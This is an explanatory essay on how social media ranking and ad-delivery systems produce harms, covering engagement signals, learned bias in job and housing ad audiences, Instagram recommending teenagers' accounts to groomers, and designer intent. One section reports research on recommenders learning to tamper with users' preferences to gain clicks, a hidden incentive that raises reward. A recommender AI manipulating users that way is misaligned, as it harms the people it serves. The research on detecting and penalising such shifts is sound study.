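The researchers checked that conclusion in a separate experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts in a future task. Asking for more money suggests that someone finds the posts unpleasant, and it is harder to dismiss than a survey opinion because money is at stake. The results were mixed, but some toxic posts left people worse off even though toxicity attracted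 clicks. Curiosity explains this well, since people also slow down to look at car accidents without wanting to see more of them.

### Which actions count

Even if every click revealed a preference, a system could not simply follow the clicks, because the same person's actions can suggest conflicting preferences. When a user likes friendly posts but replies to hostile ones, X has to decide which signal matters more. Gault quotes Nikita Bier, formerly of X, as saying that the extra weight on replies to friends' posts reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, the company greatly changed what people saw in about a month, while their tastes presumably changed very little.

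Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argued that designers should also consider how much thought goes into each action. Snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than careful ones, so a system that learns from snap decisions may learn prejudices that its users would reject. In their model, the probability that someone engages with a post is

$$P(\text{engage}) = \frac{e^{u(1-bg)}}{1+e^{u(1-bg)}}$$

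where $u$ is how much the person wants the post, $g$ is 1 if it comes from someone outside their own group and 0 if not, and $b$ is the bias, which is larger when people choose quickly. Suppose two posts both have $u = 1$. The person engages with the one from their own group 73% of the time. With a bias of 0.1, they engage with the other post 71% of the time, and with a hurried bias of 0.5 only 62% of the time. A system trained on the hurried choices would rank the second post lower, although the person wants both equally.

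In one experiment, researchers asked 981 people to choose four films from a list. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes to choose, and others had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds. The rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the stranger seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for the others. The researchers then trained a recommender system on each set of choices. It ranked films recommended by the person's own group 2.7 places higher than other films when trained on the rushed choices, and about one place higher when trained on the unhurried ones.

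A second experiment, with 753 white men, gives weaker support. The recommender trained on rushed choices again favoured the men's own group more, by 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the other recommender, but the men's choices showed no significant favouritism in either condition. Agan and colleagues explain that a model averages over many similar choices, which can reveal a bias too small to detect in the raw data.

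They then looked for the same pattern on Facebook. In video calls, 662 American users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person among the first 60 items in their feeds. Facebook ranked posts from friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts from other friends. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap was 1.11 places. The researchers detected no bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, and users said they think more carefully about whom to add as a friend.

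This comparison is loose because the two systems differ in other ways. For friend suggestions, the researchers also asked how familiar each person was, not how much the user wanted to see them. The figures for 104 American participants whose recent activity the researchers recorded are more informative. Of the ten posts these users said they most wanted to see, 44.7% came from people of their own race, compared with 59.9% of the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. The share among the first ten posts Facebook showed them fell between the two, at 50.5%.

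More deliberate actions do not always reflect people's values better, however. Agan and colleagues treat commenting on a video as more deliberate than letting it play, but Epstein and colleagues found that replies matched people's values less than any other form of engagement they studied. A designer who gave the most weight to deliberate actions could therefore end up promoting quarrels.

Companies have alternatives to relying on engagement. Agan and colleagues propose surveying a small sample of users to learn which kinds of post attract more clicks than people's stated interest would predict, then ranking such posts lower for everyone. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many companies already use predicted survey answers in ranking and that doing so can keep users coming back. Companies still rely mainly on engagement, partly because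 survey answers are scarce and advertising revenue depends on the time people spend.

Another option is to let users decide. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built sliders that let people set how much each of 19 values counts in their feeds. The resulting feeds differed substantially from ones ranked by engagement. People recognized the effect of their settings better than chance, but less reliably when they adjusted several values at once (61.5% of the time) than when they adjusted one (72.6%). Such controls still depend on people knowing what they want and being willing to use them.

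### Low-quality news on a chronological feed

The best evidence that companies did not create the whole appetite for bad material comes from platforms that don't rank by engagement. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) covers nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites, mostly from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. It rates the sites using judgments by fact-checkers, journalists and academics, and compares posts by the same person so that differences between popular and unpopular accounts could not distort the result.

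A person's links to the lowest-quality sites drew about 7% more likes and reshares than the same person's links to the highest-quality ones. Lower-quality links drew more engagement on all seven platforms. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, and similar in a sample of channels on Telegram, a messaging app. Engagement ranking therefore can't be a but-for cause of the pattern on Mastodon, and users of the other platforms would probably favour lower-quality links to some extent even without engagement ranking.

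High-quality links were far more common and drew much more engagement in total, so the result does not mean that people prefer falsehoods. The gap came more from weak engagement with a few large outlets, such as *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, than from enthusiasm for dubious sites. Because the study was observational, it cannot rule out that people posted low-quality links on livelier topics or with more provocative comments. Likes and reshares also show only what people react to, not whether they are glad to have seen it.

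Mosleh and colleagues could count views only on X, where low-quality links had an advantage in views only a fifth as large as their advantage in engagement. They suggest that X's ranking may have limited the reach of posts with these links, or that the people who repost them have few followers.

Kalra (2025) tested the role of personalization in an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, some of whom received random posts instead of ranked ones. Those users' exposure to toxic posts, many of them hateful towards minorities, fell by 27%, so the ranking had been contributing to it. But they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, which suggests that some people wanted such material. Their overall use fell by 35%, which is a large drop, but random posts are an unusually unattractive alternative, and a company could make a less drastic change.

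### Users who did not click

The defence also treats users as a single group that both asks for the harmful material and suffers from it. The people targeted by a hateful post may not use the platform at all. In Agan and colleagues' model, a system that pools data can also learn a bias from some users and apply it to others who don't share it.

Users' behaviour is also partly a response to what they have seen. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from users, without altering anything the users wrote, those users' later posts became significantly less toxic. Some of the hostility that a company could attribute to its users was therefore a reaction to posts its platform had shown them.

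## Harmful behaviour that the system learned and nobody specified

A trained system can also behave in ways that no user asked for and no engineer specified. For example, a job advert may reach mostly men although the employer wanted to reach everyone and the platform has no rule about men. Companies often respond to complaints by saying that they never told the software to do this. Even when that is true, it does not settle how much their choices contributed.

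### A test for learned behaviour

Let $B(O, D)$ be what a system does after engineers train it to pursue objective $O$ on data $D$. A pattern in that behaviour is learned if nobody wrote it as a rule and it depends on the data, so that training on other realistic data $D'$ would remove or change it:

$$B(O, D) \neq B(O, D')$$

The first step of the test is to retrain the system on different data with the same objective, which would remove a learned pattern but not a hand-written rule. The second step is to train it on the original data for a different objective $O'$. If the pattern weakens, the designers' objective contributed to it.

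Suppose a platform delivers an advert for warehouse jobs to an audience that is half men and half women. The numbers are invented.

| Objective | Training data | Men among the people shown the advert |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Past records, in which men clicked on such adverts more often | 70% |
| Clicks | Records in which men and women clicked equally often | 50% |
| Reaching as many people as possible | Past records | 55% |

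The skew is learned, because it disappears when the data change. But most of it also disappears when the objective changes, so the decision to optimise for clicks was also a cause.

### Two ways an advert can miss women

Outsiders can't retrain a platform's models, but anyone can buy adverts, so advertising is the best place to look for learned behaviour. The advertiser supplies the text and picture and chooses an audience, a budget and a goal, such as clicks. The platform then decides which members of the audience see the advert, a step called delivery. Researchers can run two adverts at the same time with the same audience and budget, and the platform will report roughly who saw each one.

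Platforms usually choose between adverts by auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses to score each advert for each user:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 for a click on a job advert and the quality score is zero. If Meta predicts a 3% chance of a click from a man and 1% from a woman, the advert is worth 3 cents for him and 1 cent for her. If the best rival advert is worth 2 cents for either of them, only the man sees the job advert.

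Now suppose the prediction is 3% for both the man and the woman, but a cosmetics company has bid enough to make its advert worth 4 cents for the woman. Again only the man sees the job advert, this time because of another advertiser's bid rather than a learned prediction.

### Same audience, same budget, different viewers

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues separated these causes on Facebook. They advertised 11 kinds of job, using five different pictures for each, to the same audience at the same time and with the same budget. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the researchers built the audience from North Carolina voter records, taking white voters from some areas and Black voters from others, which let them infer race from location.

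Facebook showed the adverts for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. Audiences for housing adverts ranged from 51% to more than 72% Black. Competition from other advertisers can't explain these differences, because it was the same for all the job adverts, which targeted the same people.

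Ali and colleagues tested whether viewers' reactions explained the skewed audiences, for example because men had clicked on the lumber adverts in the first few hours and Facebook had adjusted. They made pictures that were 98% transparent, which looked like a blank white square to people but which software could still read. When the researchers advertised to all American users, the audience was 58% male for hidden pictures of stereotypically masculine subjects and 44% male for feminine ones. Visible versions produced similar results. In another experiment, they swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding advert and a cosmetics advert after six and a half hours. The audiences' gender balance reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

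Facebook was therefore relying on associations that it had before these adverts ran. They probably came from users' reactions to earlier adverts, in which case the origin was still user feedback, but from other people. A woman who wanted to work in a lumber yard could miss the advert because of what other women had clicked on. Ali and colleagues could not inspect the code, so they could not rule out a hand-written rule that linked certain pictures to men. However, Facebook's description of its auction refers to estimates of how users will respond, which makes a learned association much more likely.

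### A gap that may have come from prices

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found a gender gap that probably had a different cause. They tested an advert for careers in science and technology on Facebook in 191 countries, and asked Facebook to show it to both men and women. Men saw it about 2.5 million times and women about 2.0 million times.

Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did, at an average rate of 0.167% compared with 0.131%, so Facebook probably did not show it to fewer women because it had learned that they were less likely to click. Women were also at least as active on Facebook as men. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached was no larger in countries where women had less education or took less part in the labour market, which counts against the idea that the system had learned local prejudice.

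Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that women's attention cost more. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women. A possible reason is that women who clicked on adverts from a separate online retailer were more likely than men to add something to their basket. An advertiser bidding the same amount for everyone would then lose a larger share of the auctions for women than for men. Ali and colleagues' results support this. When they ran one advert with different daily budgets, the audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones.

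If this explanation is right, the gap came from other companies' bids, which mattered only because Facebook sells attention by auction. It did not come from any of the three sources discussed so far, since Facebook's staff did not choose it, its models did not learn it, and users' reactions to the advert favoured women. Lambrecht and Tucker called their evidence about bids "suggestive rather than conclusive" because they saw suggested bids and not the auctions themselves. When they repeated the test on a small scale on Instagram, men did click more often and women received only about 14% of the views, so learned predictions may have played a part there.

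The researchers also tried to fix the imbalance by running separate campaigns for men and women. Facebook rejected the adverts because its rules against discrimination forbid job adverts that exclude either gender.

### Two employers, one kind of job

A platform could defend the skewed delivery of a job advert by arguing that its system shows the advert to qualified people. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this defence with pairs of jobs that needed similar qualifications at companies whose workforces had different gender balances. One pair was delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

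The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. In all nine comparisons on Facebook, the company with more female employees had a significantly more female audience. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant difference, and the ninth showed a small one in the opposite direction.

Comparing two employers is about as close as an outsider can get to changing the training data, because the work and the audience stay almost the same while the platform's records about the employer differ. The result suggests that Facebook had learned who usually responds to each company. Its predictions may have been accurate, since women may really have been more interested in driving for Instacart. Imana and colleagues argued that even accurate predictions might be unlawful, because American law allows employers to favour people for their qualifications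 but not for their gender.

In the second step of the test, they ran new adverts and asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, instead of finding people likely to apply. The gap narrowed for all three pairs but was still significant in seven of nine comparisons. Asking for likely applicants therefore seems to have caused only part of the skew. The advertiser chooses the objective from a list that the platform offers, so both are responsible for that part. Imana and colleagues considered the platform responsible for the skew that remained when the advertiser had asked only for reach.

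This was an imperfect version of the test because the researchers changed the goal of a campaign rather than the objective for which Facebook had trained its models, and because they ran the two sets of adverts at different times.

### Meta's correction and the lawsuit over college adverts

These audits describe a system that Meta has since changed. In 2022 it settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to limit the skew in housing adverts. It later extended the correction to adverts for jobs and credit. The settlement measures skew, which it calls variance, as

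$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

where $d_g$ is group $g$'s share of the views of one advert, and $e_g$ is the group's share of all recent advert views among the people the advertiser targeted. If men and women each account for half of recent views but an advert gets 40% of its views from men and 60% from women, its variance is 0.1. While an advert runs, Meta's software raises or lowers its bids for different users to bring the variance down. This offsets what the models have learned without removing it.

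In 2025, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical adverts for things like golf and hair products, and switched the correction on for one advert in each pair by labelling it as a housing advert. In all 18 pairs that measured variance by race, it was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate the target shares from the corrected adverts, which may make the correction look somewhat more accurate than it is. But the change was large. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience for a hair-product advert without the correction, and 43–44% with it.

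When the same advert was labelled as a job or credit advert, its audience was still 55–60% Black. This comparison covered only one advert and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied a weaker correction where the settlement did not bind it. The remaining skew may have begun as learned behaviour, but designers chose how much of it to leave in place.

On average, corrected adverts also reached 9.82% fewer people and cost advertisers 12.02% more per thousand people reached. In four of six tests with the hair-product advert, both groups compared saw less of it with the correction. The settlement's measure also counts views rather than people, so if the target is an even split, an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero.

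Adverts for education fell outside the settlement. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) paired for-profit colleges with public universities that were about as easy to get into. The for-profit colleges' students are more often Black, and their graduates may do poorly in the job market. Using neutral pictures, the researchers found that Meta showed the for-profit adverts to relatively more Black users in all three pairs, and the difference was significant in two. The skew grew when they used pictures like those in the colleges' own advertising. They suggest that Meta's models learned from for-profit colleges' past marketing to Black Americans. If so, a later college's adverts could still be shown disproportionately to Black users even if the college advertises to everyone.

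The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta over this pattern in Washington, D.C., in February 2025. The D.C. Superior Court allowed the case to proceed that July (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Brody (2025) reports in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* that the court called the alleged practice "archetypal" discrimination. At this stage, a court rules on whether the allegations would break the law if true, not on whether they are true. Researchers have also extended advert audits to other platforms and traits. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), for example, examines whether the price of a user's phone affects the adverts TikTok shows them.

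### Teenagers' accounts recommended to groomers

A more serious example emerged from a trial in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court. According to the court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Meta ran an internal test in June 2019 to assess inappropriate interactions with children on Instagram. Meta found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", meaning adults who befriend children in order to abuse them, belonged to teenagers. It also found that Instagram recommended similar accounts to people who followed minors' accounts, and showed them photos of teenagers on the Explore page.

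The court's account doesn't suggest that anyone wrote a rule to introduce predators to children. Recommending accounts like the ones a user already follows is a general method, and it is harmless for someone who follows gardeners. The same adult would presumably have received different recommendations if his or her history had been different, even if the system's objective had been the same. The harmful pattern therefore depended on data, and much of the relevant data came from the people who posed the danger, so the teenagers did not have to click on anything for the pattern to arise.

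The objective also contributed to the harm. The court found that Meta's features recommend children's accounts to predators when the algorithms predict that this will lead to engagement. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, including people whose interest is little girls. An effective filter could have kept minors' accounts out of such recommendations without any change to the objective or the data, so its absence was also a but-for cause.

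To judge from the 26% figure how strongly Instagram tailored its recommendations to groomers, we would need the corresponding figure for other adults, who may also have been recommended some teenagers' accounts. The finding about people who followed minors is better evidence of tailoring. The court also cites an internal chat from October 2020 in which a Meta employee said that the People You May Know feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that violated the company's rules. This is one employee's statement, and the court does not explain in its findings how the number was calculated.

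Meta had a written record of the problem after June 2019, whatever its staff had expected beforehand. The behaviour was still learned, but from then on Meta could decide whether to leave it in place.

### Whether a system could learn to change its users

In all these examples, the system responds to people as they are, or as it predicts them to be. Some researchers have proposed that a recommender system could also learn to change people, because the changed users would click more or be easier to predict.

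Krueger and colleagues described the general problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). If engineers judge a system by how accurately it predicts clicks, it can improve by learning more about its users, which is what the engineers want, or by making recommendations that make the users more predictable. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change in a system's data that the system causes, such as a change in what its users like. For example, if someone clicks on half the posts they see and nothing distinguishes those posts from the others, the best possible guess is right 50% of the time. If the feed turns that person into someone who clicks on 90% of posts about one topic, guessing "click" for every post on that topic is right 90% of the time.

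An invented example shows when a recommender system would get more clicks by changing a user's taste. A person clicks on 50% of the moderate political posts they see. They click on only 40% of angry posts at first, but seeing one changes their taste, and from then on they click on 70%. The system shows one post per visit.

| Number of visits that count | Expected clicks from moderate posts | Expected clicks from angry posts |
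|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

A system that maximizes clicks on the current visit shows the moderate post. One that maximizes clicks over two or more visits shows the angry post, which gets slightly fewer clicks at first but leads to more later. The system can learn this through enough trial and error, without any concept of persuasion or politics.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh studied recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. They defined "user tampering" with a causal diagram in which recommendations influence the user's preferences, and those preferences influence later clicks, which count towards the system's reward. In their simulation of a media recommender, a standard method called Q-learning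 learned to make recommendations that altered the simulated users' preferences.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to detect the problem before a system goes live. The method learns from data how preferences change, predicts the changes that a new recommender would cause, and penalizes unwanted ones during training. In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty caused preference changes that were significantly closer to those the researchers had defined as safe.

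Deciding which changes are safe is difficult because people's tastes also change for good reasons, such as discovering a kind of music they come to love. Measuring change from the user's original preferences would count that discovery as damage. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can observe a person's true preferences, so their method infers them from behaviour using an assumed model of how people choose.

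These simulations show that user tampering can happen when recommendations affect preferences and the system's reward depends on what users do later. They don't show how strong either link is on a real platform. Experiments on live platforms provide some evidence that recommendations change users' opinions and behaviour. Using X's ranked feed for seven weeks changed some people's political opinions and which accounts they followed, and the celebrity bedtime campaign was followed by weeks of heavier use. But neither experiment showed that the system had selected its recommendations because they would produce these changes.

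The second step of the test for learned behaviour would provide stronger evidence. A platform could train two versions of its recommender on the same data, rewarding one for immediate clicks and the other for engagement over several months. If the long-term version changed users' tastes more, in ways that made them click more, it would probably have learned to tamper with those tastes.

The main objection is that a system built to predict the next click has little incentive to tamper with its users. The actions that X says it predicts, such as liking a post or muting its author, are responses to the post on the screen. Engineers train such a model on a log of past events, so changing users in the future cannot improve the score of its predictions. This is a strong argument against tampering by that kind of model, but a feedback loop could still change people's tastes unintentionally, which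 could do as much harm.

The objection is weaker for systems that companies train to maximize engagement over a longer period. Reinforcement learning alone does not create an incentive to change users' tastes. OneMall, Kuaishou's shopping recommender, uses a reward based on predicted clicks and purchases. If that reward covers only the current list of products, changing the shopper's future tastes does not increase it.

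Krueger and colleagues also warned that an incentive can be present but "hidden", meaning that the system behaves as if the incentive did not exist until engineers change how they train it. The way companies choose between systems could have a similar effect. Suppose engineers test 50 versions of a next-click model and keep the one whose users spend the most time on the app three months later. None of the models has been trained to change anyone, but if one of them makes users more compulsive, the engineers may keep it, seeing only that people are spending more time on the app.

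## What designers chose, knew and intended

An engineer may keep a version of a feed because people spend more time on it, without knowing that it makes them use it compulsively. Another may know this and keep it anyway. Their users get the same feed, but most people would blame the second engineer more.

Designers occasionally intend the effect that people complain about. In February 2023, Twitter users found their feeds full of posts by Elon Musk, who had bought the company a few months earlier. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, engineers had built a system to promote Musk's posts after he demanded a fix. More often, designers have another goal and knowingly accept a harm that comes with it. Meta found in a 2019 test that Instagram was recommending teenagers' accounts to groomers. Any such recommendation that Meta could have prevented after the test, but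 did not, was a known side effect.

Designers can also ignore a risk that they should have seen. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its feed may lead users into "rabbit holes" of videos about subjects such as sadness or weight loss. TikTok disputes this. Other effects are unforeseeable, or nearly so. Few people would have guessed that the campaign in which celebrities urged people to go to bed would increase use for weeks, though a company that repeated it after seeing those results would not have the same excuse.

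### A formal test of intention

It is often hard to tell whether someone intended a harm or only accepted it. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed a counterfactual test. Roughly, people intend an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected that outcome. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one does not intend to kill that one person, because they would have diverted it even if the person had been sure to survive.

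This rough test fails when someone has two goals and either would be reason enough to act. In one of the paper's examples, a man plants a bomb to kill two people. He would still have planted it if it could kill only the first, or only the second, so the rough test implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore apply the test to sets of outcomes.

Let $a$ be the action taken and $R$ a set of alternatives to it. $U(a)$ is the expected utility of $a$, meaning the value to the agent of each possible result, weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. $U(a', X_a)$ is the expected utility of doing $a'$ instead while the outcomes in the set $X$ still turn out as they would have under $a$. The agent intends to affect the outcomes in $X$ if

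$$U(a) \le \max_{a' \in R} U(a', X_a)$$

and no smaller set contained in $X$ also meets this condition. In words, if the agent could have had everything in $X$ without doing $a$, some alternative would have been at least as good. A further condition identifies the result that the agent intends, which is the best one they thought possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, and intends a cure even if the patient dies.

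Suppose a team wants more engagement, knows that anger engages people, and is considering a higher weight on emoji reactions. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that it expects a gain of 6 from extra friendly reactions, a gain of 4 from extra angry ones, and a loss of 2 from complaints and bad press about the anger. Raising the weight is then worth 6 + 4 − 2 = 8 to the team. A second team has the same expectations except that it expects a gain of only 1 from angry reactions, so the change is worth 5 to that team.

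| What the team could have without raising the weight | Value to the first team | Value to the second team |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 | 0 |
| The extra friendly reactions | 6 | 6 |
| The extra angry reactions, including their cost | 2 | −1 |
| Both | 8 | 5 |
| *For comparison: raising the weight* | *8* | *5* |

The first team would still want to raise the weight if it already had the friendly reactions, because 8 is more than 6. It would lose its reason to act only if it already had both the friendly and the angry reactions, so it intends both. The second team would be better off with just the friendly reactions, so the anger is a known side effect. In this example, a team intends the anger if it expects to gain more from the anger than it loses.

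The first team might reply that it wanted people to click on the angry emoji but never wanted them to be upset. Whether this reply works depends on how the outcomes are described. If clicking and being upset are separate outcomes, the team intends only the clicks, since it would gladly have the clicks without the distress. If they are a single outcome, as in the table, it intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same problem in a version of the trolley case where hitting the one person stops the trolley. They suggest treating two outcomes as one when the agent can't imagine the first without the second. Treating clicking and being upset as one seems too strict for angry reactions in general, because people also use them on news of an injustice that they are glad to have read, but it is more reasonable for posts that insult the reader.

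The intention we infer also depends on which alternatives we consider. In another of the paper's examples, someone saves one stranger instead of two others because saving the two would have ruined a new pair of shoes. Compared with doing nothing, the person intended to save a life. The wish to protect the shoes becomes apparent only if saving the two is among the alternatives. To judge a ranking team, we would similarly need to know which other rankings it had considered and rejected.

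### Facebook's five-point reactions

The formal test requires knowledge of what people believed and valued, which outsiders have to infer. A weight set by hand is strong evidence that someone made a choice, but weaker evidence of why. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported from internal documents that Facebook began in 2017 to count an emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as worth five likes. In 2018 Facebook redesigned its ranking to promote what it called meaningful social interactions. According to *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*, a like was then worth one point, a reaction five and a significant comment 30, before multipliers for how people were connected.

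Merrill and Oremus describe a commercial motive, since posts with many reactions tended to keep people on Facebook. Nieman Lab (2021) gives another explanation from the company, that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so shows the post made a stronger impression. Both motives could have been genuine. Facebook gave "love" the same weight as "angry", which suggests it wanted strong reactions of any kind. A higher weight on "angry" alone would have been much better evidence that it wanted anger.

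The evidence that people at Facebook knew about the risk is stronger. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes an employee's warning that the change could lead to a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". One employee's warning does not show what the people in charge believed. According to Nieman Lab, a 2019 report found that the redesign had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns. Anyone at Facebook who read the report had evidence that this had already happened.

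Facebook may also have chosen the weights carelessly. CNN Business reported that the company put together the first version of the 2018 system in just over a month, and that an employee asked in an internal note how anyone could use rigorous research to choose the weights in that time. A company spokeswoman said that a significant amount of research had led to the change and that Facebook had tested various versions before launch.

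Facebook eventually reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero. According to the blog post *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, this had no effect on engagement. If so, it suggests that Facebook could have removed the extra weight on anger earlier with little loss of engagement. It does not establish that the anger was an unintended side effect in 2017, because intention depends on what the team believed then, and it apparently believed that reactions in general kept people engaged.

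### A special rule for Musk's posts

A rule written for one person is better evidence of purpose than a general weight, because it has fewer innocent explanations. Platformer, drawing on interviews and documents, reported that Twitter wrote such a rule for Elon Musk. During the 2023 Super Bowl, a tweet by Musk received about 9.1 million impressions and one by President Joe Biden nearly 29 million. Musk's deputies told engineers that they would lose their jobs if they did not fix the problem, and about 80 people worked on it. By the next afternoon, they had introduced code that multiplied the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000 and let them bypass quality filters and the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. Staff called this a "power user multiplier", but it applied only to Musk. The company soon lowered the factor but kept the boost.

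Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a "disgruntled employee", according to Fortune (2023). However, *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) described data collected by a researcher at Queensland University of Technology that appeared to support Platformer's account. There may also have been a real fault, since some engineers estimated that Musk's tweets were appearing only about half as often as they should. A fault would explain why the engineers started work, but not why they needed a multiplier of 1,000 for one account.

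If Platformer's account is accurate, Musk intended people to see more of his own posts. This is weak evidence of a political aim, because someone who wants attention might order the same thing. The episode does show how quickly the owner could get engineers to override the ranking.

### What outsiders can learn from X's code

Twitter published part of its ranking code in March 2023, and the code included a deliberate advantage for paying subscribers. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, this advantage could double a subscriber's score among people who did not follow them and quadruple it among those who did. The code is direct evidence that Twitter chose to favour paying users, so nobody has to infer it from the feed.

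The release also contained code that measured how often Twitter showed tweets from particular groups of users. Twitter soon deleted it from the public version. The code is relevant to what staff knew, because it gave them a way to notice if a change affected some groups more than others. It measured reach rather than increasing it, so it was not evidence of a political boost.

The published weights were also choices. The blog helloai lists weights of about −369 for a predicted report of a post and +75 for a reply that the author engages with. But the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter had already changed its weights once since the release, and Social Media Today reported that the company then failed to keep the public code up to date. The 2023 code may therefore not match even the feed that Gauthier and colleagues studied a few months later.

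X published a new version on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised monthly updates, according to PPC Land. The system in the May 2026 release relies much more on learning, although people still set the weights and filters. In the release notes, X also describes two hand-written adjustments. One lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, and the other changes the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow.

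X's notes describe no rule that favours a party or politician. If X runs the code it has published, the absence of such a rule is some evidence against a hand-written political boost, but it shows little about what the network has learned. Outsiders can't reproduce real feeds to check, because the release includes only a small version of the trained model. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* also expresses doubt that publishing part of the code will clarify matters.

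Replacing written rules with a learned model also leaves less evidence of what designers intended. A reader of the 2023 code could find the advantage it gave subscribers. Today an engineer might be able to favour a group by changing the training data, a change that would not appear in the ranking code.

### Internal tests and what managers did next

A company's own experiments can provide the best evidence, especially alongside a record of the decisions that followed. A test result shows that someone knew about an effect by a certain date. If managers then choose between the versions tested, their choice also indicates how much the harm mattered to them. Suppose a test finds that a calmer ranking would cut hostile posts by a fifth and time spent by 0.1%. If managers read the result and reject the calmer ranking to keep that 0.1%, they have knowingly accepted the hostile posts.

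Such records need careful reading because managers may have rejected a version for another reason, such as a technical fault, and a result may never have reached the person who decided. Staff at a large company also disagree with one another. The internal Facebook documents that Gizmodo published include a presentation from May 2018 in which an employee asked, "Is Ranking Good?" The question suggests debate within the company but doesn't show what its leaders concluded. Companies can also avoid creating this kind of evidence by running fewer tests, and they would have a reason to do so if the law punished only proven knowledge.

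### Did Musk tilt X to the right?

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking promoted conservative posts in summer 2023. Musk had owned the company for more than six months by then, and he publicly endorsed Donald Trump about a year later. These facts don't show that Musk wanted the tilt. Gauthier and colleagues point out that Twitter's own experiment had already measured a tilt to the right in 2020, under different owners.

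The earlier result makes the tilt in 2023 much weaker evidence of intent. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that Musk did or did not set out to favour the right. They expect to find a tilt 95% of the time if he did, and 30% of the time if he did not. Finding one raises the probability of intent from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 76%. Once they learn that the tilt existed before, they might expect to find one 80% of the time even without intent, so the probability of intent is only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. These figures are invented, but the evidence would weaken in the same way with other plausible ones.

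The earlier tilt does not clear Musk either. Twitter had published the finding before Musk bought the company, so Musk may have known about the tilt and chosen to leave it, which would make it an accepted side effect. Musk could also have increased it. The two studies can't show whether the tilt grew, because they measured different things. The first compared the reach of legislators' tweets in seven countries, while the second examined which kinds of account appeared in American users' feeds.

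A better comparison would apply the same measure to the same accounts before and after the takeover. Even then, changes in who used the platform and what they clicked on could have caused an increase. A sudden jump on the day of a code change would be stronger evidence, and the engineers' instructions for that change would be stronger still.

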